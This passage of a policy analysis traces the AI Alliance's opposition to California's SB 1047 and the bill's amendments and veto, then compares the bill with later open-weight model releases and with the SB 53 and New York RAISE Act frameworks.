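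Later open models are much more capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. The model produced one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The developers already knew about the flaws and had written the fixes, so they needed to deliver them faster, and access to an equally good model would not have solved that problem. An attack on a browser is far short of the bill's $500 million of damage to infrastructure, but the result counts against the idea that equal access to AI automatically favours the defence.

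### Open models since the veto

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, it never gave any company a reason to withhold a model, but Meta began withholding its strongest ones anyway. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* that Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, was Meta's first AI model without open weights. In August, Meta said it would focus on open weights after all, as Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), and released a small model called Muse Glimmer.

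On 15 October, Meta followed with a much larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). A few days earlier, it had unveiled two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would make it older than the closed Muse Spark 1.3. Meta now releases weaker models openly and keeps stronger ones closed, as critics expected companies to do under SB 1047.

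Its licence also limits access. Lambert, whose newsletter signed the July statement, reports that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, and that users must accept a policy on permitted uses. Most start-ups earn far less than that.

Before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta tested it for the most severe risks and concluded that it met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. SB 1047 would have required a similar assessment, so testing alone evidently does not stop Meta from releasing a large model. It is less clear whether Meta would have been as confident if the state's attorney general could challenge its conclusion.

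The other large American companies have done less to fill the gap. The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, and the larger has about 117 billion parameters. IBM has continued to publish its Granite models, but they are small and meant for business use. The largest in the Granite 4.0 family, released in October 2025, has about 32 billion parameters.

Chinese companies have gone much further. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi. Lambert ranks it and GLM 5.3 above Muse Spark Open. He writes that without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one.

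American developers are turning to Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the ranking probably overstates the Chinese share of all AI use. But The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes the same trend among start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The report it covers, by the Republican chairs of two House committees, says companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

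This complicates the last step in the Alliance's argument. When American companies withheld their best weights, many builders switched to Chinese open models, so they kept their access without having to rely on proprietary ones. Lofgren's worry about competitiveness therefore looks better founded than the Alliance's worry about start-ups. The trend is also a problem for Lessig's position, since these builders seem to care more about price and performance than about whether a Californian developer has promised to take reasonable care.

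It is uncertain whether any of these models would have been large enough for SB 1047 to cover. Meta's announcement gives no figure for training computation. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data or how many chip-hours Kimi K3 took, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But the article reports that Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, which allows a rough estimate. At six operations per active parameter per token, Kimi K3 would have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations only after about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times the data Meta used for Llama 3. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token and would have needed about 400 trillion tokens. Both models therefore probably stayed below the threshold in their main training run, although this estimate leaves out the computation added by later stages of training.

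The May 2024 text of the bill, which the Alliance's letter opposed, included a performance test. It would probably have covered today's leading open models, because they almost certainly match the performance of a model that could have been trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The version that Newsom vetoed might have covered none of them.

### A fairer test of the predictions

The Alliance predicted that companies would withhold models because of SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so the years since show only what companies do without it. Meta's retreat shows that a company can have other reasons to close a model, though the bill might still have added to them. If Meta had closed Muse Spark under the bill, the closure would have looked like strong evidence for the opponents' prediction. That evidence would have been misleading, because Meta closed the model even without the bill.

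Comparing California with other states would not help much either, because people anywhere can download published weights. A better test would use the size threshold of a law that did take effect. If legal risk makes developers withhold weights, open releases should become rarer just above the threshold after the law starts, and perhaps more common just below it. Closed models of the same sizes should show a weaker pattern, since their developers face the same duties but keep control of the model. Comparing the two groups before and after the law starts would separate its effect from the general shift towards closed models.

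Later state laws might make such a comparison possible, though the duties they impose differ from SB 1047's. The AI Alliance (2025) has already warned that one of them, New York's RAISE Act, would undermine the state's role as a hub for AI innovation. However, few companies train models near the threshold, so a single decision by Meta could change the result.

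## The letter's part in the campaign, the veto and later laws

The AI Alliance was an early opponent of SB 1047. It published its letter in May 2024, shortly before or after the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. The best-known letters from start-ups, investors and members of Congress came later.

Trade associations had started even earlier. On 26 March, CalChamber (2024) and seven other groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill's requirements were impractical, "if not technically infeasible". The Alliance used that phrase weeks later, and it became the Alliance's most quoted. The groups also warned that making developers liable for other people's uses of a model would impede open source.

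### How the opponents' arguments differed

Open source was the Alliance's main argument but a minor theme for the trade associations. It took up two of the five bullet points near the end of their March letter, alongside complaints about data centres, penalties and the proposed regulator. The Alliance also included universities and research bodies, which made it harder for legislators to dismiss as an industry lobby.

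The letter closest to the Alliance's came from Meta, which had co-founded the group. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would deter innovation in California and discourage the release of open models like Llama, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

Start-up founders were more worried about prison. The incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". This was wrong, because the jail risk was for perjury, which requires knowingly lying, but it was more alarming than the Alliance's point about control over downloaded weights.

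On 1 July, Wiener publicly accused Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements", as Fortune (2024) reported. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a 14-page legal letter. The firm criticised the perjury penalty and argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. It also argued that developers could escape the bill's duties by leaving California, because nothing in the text tied those duties to doing business there.

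Andreessen Horowitz put open source last among its seven main complaints, but the argument was new. The bill would have created an advisory committee on open-source AI, which Wiener had presented as a form of support but the firm saw as a threat. The bill already set minimum duties for every covered model, so the committee's guidelines could only add to them for open developers. Courts might then treat the guidelines as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, even if they were not binding. This was a fair legal point, though the guidelines could also have helped developers who followed them show that they had been careful.

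Members of Congress joined the campaign in August. In a letter of 7 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren cited a July report in which a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised monitoring the risks of open weights rather than restricting them for the time being. The report supported her case better than the Alliance's examples of useful open models did, but the agency was judging the evidence available in 2024, and the bill was about models larger than any that existed then. A later letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, also from the House Science Committee Democrats, warned that the bill would give developers a reason to move to closed development.

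OpenAI (2024) argued on 21 August that frontier AI raised national security questions, which the federal government should handle. It gave only one sentence to the balance between open and closed models, which it also considered a matter for federal authorities. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision of the bill, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki.

### Who spoke for whom

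Supporters of the bill suspected that large companies were hiding behind more sympathetic groups. In *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Lovely (2024) wrote that some companies were "letting trade associations speak for them". His main example was TechNet, which opposed the bill and whose members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta. He also mocked Andreessen Horowitz for claiming to champion "little tech" while it held investments in OpenAI and Facebook. Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, sat on Facebook's board.

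Lovely did not name the AI Alliance, and the charge only partly fits it. The letter served Meta's interests, but Meta hardly hid its opposition, since it also opposed the bill under its own name. A more reasonable worry is that the Alliance's name implied that its universities and hospitals shared Meta's view, when members such as Hugging Face had taken their own positions.

Opponents charged that the bill would protect the big closed laboratories from competition. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that large software companies had "armies of lawyers" to deal with certifications, while start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel. It concluded that the bill "privileges closed-source models". Some opponents went further and called the bill a plot by the big AI companies.

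The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, answered that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it. Their opposition is good evidence against the claim of a plot, but it doesn't show that the bill would have been neutral between open and closed developers. A law can favour companies that oppose it, and SB 1047's duties were lighter for closed developers.

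### The August amendments and the final votes

The bill changed most in August after a request from Anthropic, a company that develops closed models. In July, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and most of the enforcement allowed before harm occurred. Developers would instead write their own safety plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Lovely reported that Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm.

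The amendments that followed adopted much of what Anthropic had asked for. Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division but kept a Board of Frontier Models. They replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties for false statements, which also addressed the founders' fear of prison. They changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and took away most of the attorney general's power to act before a harm occurred or was imminent. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain.

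The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9. In May, only one senator had voted against it. The bill had therefore lost some votes to the later opposition, but not nearly enough to stop it in the legislature.

The AI Alliance then published a second statement, in favour of a veto. It wrote that it supported "thoughtful AI regulation" but that the bill did not strike the right balance, and that a veto would allow a better approach. The statement is fewer than 200 words long and does not mention any of the amendments made since May, including those that narrowed the shutdown duty and limited responsibility for fine-tuned models. It also does not name any provision that the Alliance would have accepted.

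News coverage sometimes erred in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described developers as liable for harm from models "they directly control". That limit was accurate for the shutdown duty, but an open developer could still have been sued over a copy outside its control if its careless release of the weights had materially enabled the harm.

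### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention open models, model weights, fine-tuning or the shutdown duty. He made two main objections.

Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

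Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely held the first view, since opponents had spent months demanding that the bill exempt small models. But the trade associations had made both of Newsom's points in writing six months earlier. CalChamber told the Senate in March that smaller models "can present much greater risks" than larger ones, and complained that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Whether or not Newsom took his arguments from the trade associations, his message is much closer to their letters than to the Alliance's.

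If a legislature acted on Newsom's first objection, open developers might be worse off. Most open-weight models were far below the bill's threshold, so a law that also covered smaller models would reach many more of them. Acting on his second objection would suit open developers better, because it would shift responsibility to whoever uses a model. But it would do little against the main dangers the bill targeted, because a terrorist group that fine-tunes a downloaded model to help build a weapon would not comply with rules for high-risk applications.

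Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. That contradicted OpenAI's central argument and one of the trade associations' main arguments.

Wiener called the veto message contradictory for suggesting that the bill went both too far and not far enough. He added that he would have welcomed this advice while there was still time to change the text. His office published his statement with those of the bill's sponsors in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. One sponsor, Teri Olle, blamed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry".

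### How much the letter mattered

The best evidence for the letter's influence is the amendments of 5 June. They came within weeks of the letter and dealt with two of its central concerns, the shutdown of copies outside a developer's control and responsibility for models that others had fine-tuned. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* of 20 May, Wiener wrote that he was "eager to work together" on improving the bill. He later thanked members of the open-source community for criticism that had led to amendments, according to The Markup.

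Many others were making the same criticisms as the letter. The trade associations had raised them in March and again on 8 May, and open-source developers raised them with Wiener in person at a town hall. When the Assembly privacy committee's staff explained the next round of changes in June, they quoted the California Chamber of Commerce on the shutdown duty and the limited duty exemption. Their summary of the opposition named the California Chamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, but not the Alliance.

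Other letters match the August changes more closely than the Alliance's does. Anthropic had asked for the Frontier Model Division to be removed. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out on 2 August that the shutdown duty still applied to every "covered model", whether or not its developer controlled it, and the final text limited the duty to models the developer controlled. The timing doesn't prove that either letter caused a change, but both were more specific than anything the Alliance is known to have proposed.

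There is even less reason to credit the letter with the veto. Newsom had spoken against overregulation at an AI symposium in May, saying that California could end up in "a perilous position" if it chased "a shiny object". By September, he had also heard from Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and other members of Congress who urged a veto. The R Street Institute published another request for a veto from eight organisations, which did not include the Alliance.

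Supporters of the bill pointed to private influence as a reason for the veto. Astral Codex Ten singled out Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. It is plausible that Conway influenced the decision, but a donor's access to a governor is not evidence of why he made it. Newsom's veto message opens by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, an economic concern he could have had without being lobbied.

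The Alliance probably helped make open source one of the main issues in the debate. Its letter let other opponents quote a group that included well-known universities, as the Chamber of Progress did. If the Alliance had stayed silent, Wiener would very likely have made similar amendments, and Newsom would have had the same reasons for his veto.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had argued that SB 1047 would devastate open source. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

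SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do about catastrophic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls it "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 keeps the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves the main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. A smaller company above the computing threshold has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

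The law has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines deploying a model to include letting others modify or copy it, so publishing weights counts as deployment. But it omits the SB 1047 duties that open developers had disputed most, which were to have a shutdown capability, to withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk, and to vouch for derivatives. In September 2025, legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits.

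If Meta trained an open-weight model above the threshold, SB 1047 would have required it to judge whether the risk from the model and its modified copies was reasonable, and to keep the weights private if it was not. Under SB 53, Meta must say how it assesses the risk and then do what it said. It can publish the weights if its framework allows the release. The law requires security practices only for "unreleased" weights, so Meta would not have to protect files that anyone can download.

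Some uncertainty about modified copies remains. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups asked legislators to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The September text did not include such a statement. A developer must report an incident with one of "its" models within 15 days of discovering it, so it might have to decide whether a disaster involving a stranger's altered copy counts. That is a much smaller problem than SB 1047 posed, because the developer only has to file a report, and the maximum penalty for not filing is $1 million.

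The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not list the Alliance among SB 53's opponents. Anthropic supported SB 53 and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

### The RAISE Act

The AI Alliance opposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. On 10 June 2025, two days before the legislature passed the bill, the Alliance wrote to the leaders of both houses. It repeated its objection to SB 1047 almost exactly, arguing that preventing misuse was "infeasible in an open source context" because others control how people use the model. It predicted that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York.

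The bill had no full shutdown requirement. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but an open developer could comply with that rule, as with its counterpart in SB 1047, by keeping the weights private. The bill also held a developer responsible for harm caused by others only if the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. The Alliance called these concepts "untested", which was true for AI models, but courts have used foreseeability to decide negligence cases for generations.

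The Alliance made a better point about licences when it warned that developers of free models might forbid New York companies to use them. Meta had set a precedent in July 2024, when it said it would not offer its next Llama models in the European Union because of the rules there.

The letter also called the bill's computing threshold "a bad proxy for actual risk", since smaller models were already competing with the largest ones. Newsom based his veto on this objection. In its summary of the letter, the AI Alliance asked for "risk-based approaches" instead, but did not explain what these would require of a developer that releases weights.

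Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it along the lines of SB 53. New York governors often sign a bill after a late compromise, and the legislature then amends it in the next session. The amended law dropped the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, adopted SB 53's revenue threshold and cut the penalties by 90%. It takes effect in January 2027.

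The table compares the disputed provisions.

| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Yes, for models the developer controls | No | No | No |
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
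| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Alliance got most of what it wanted in New York, but the rest of the industry had pressed for the same changes. Hochul also had her own reason to follow California, because companies could then meet both states' rules with largely the same documents.

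California may still widen its law. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and it may propose criteria based on what a model can do. Such criteria could cover powerful open models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as the performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have.
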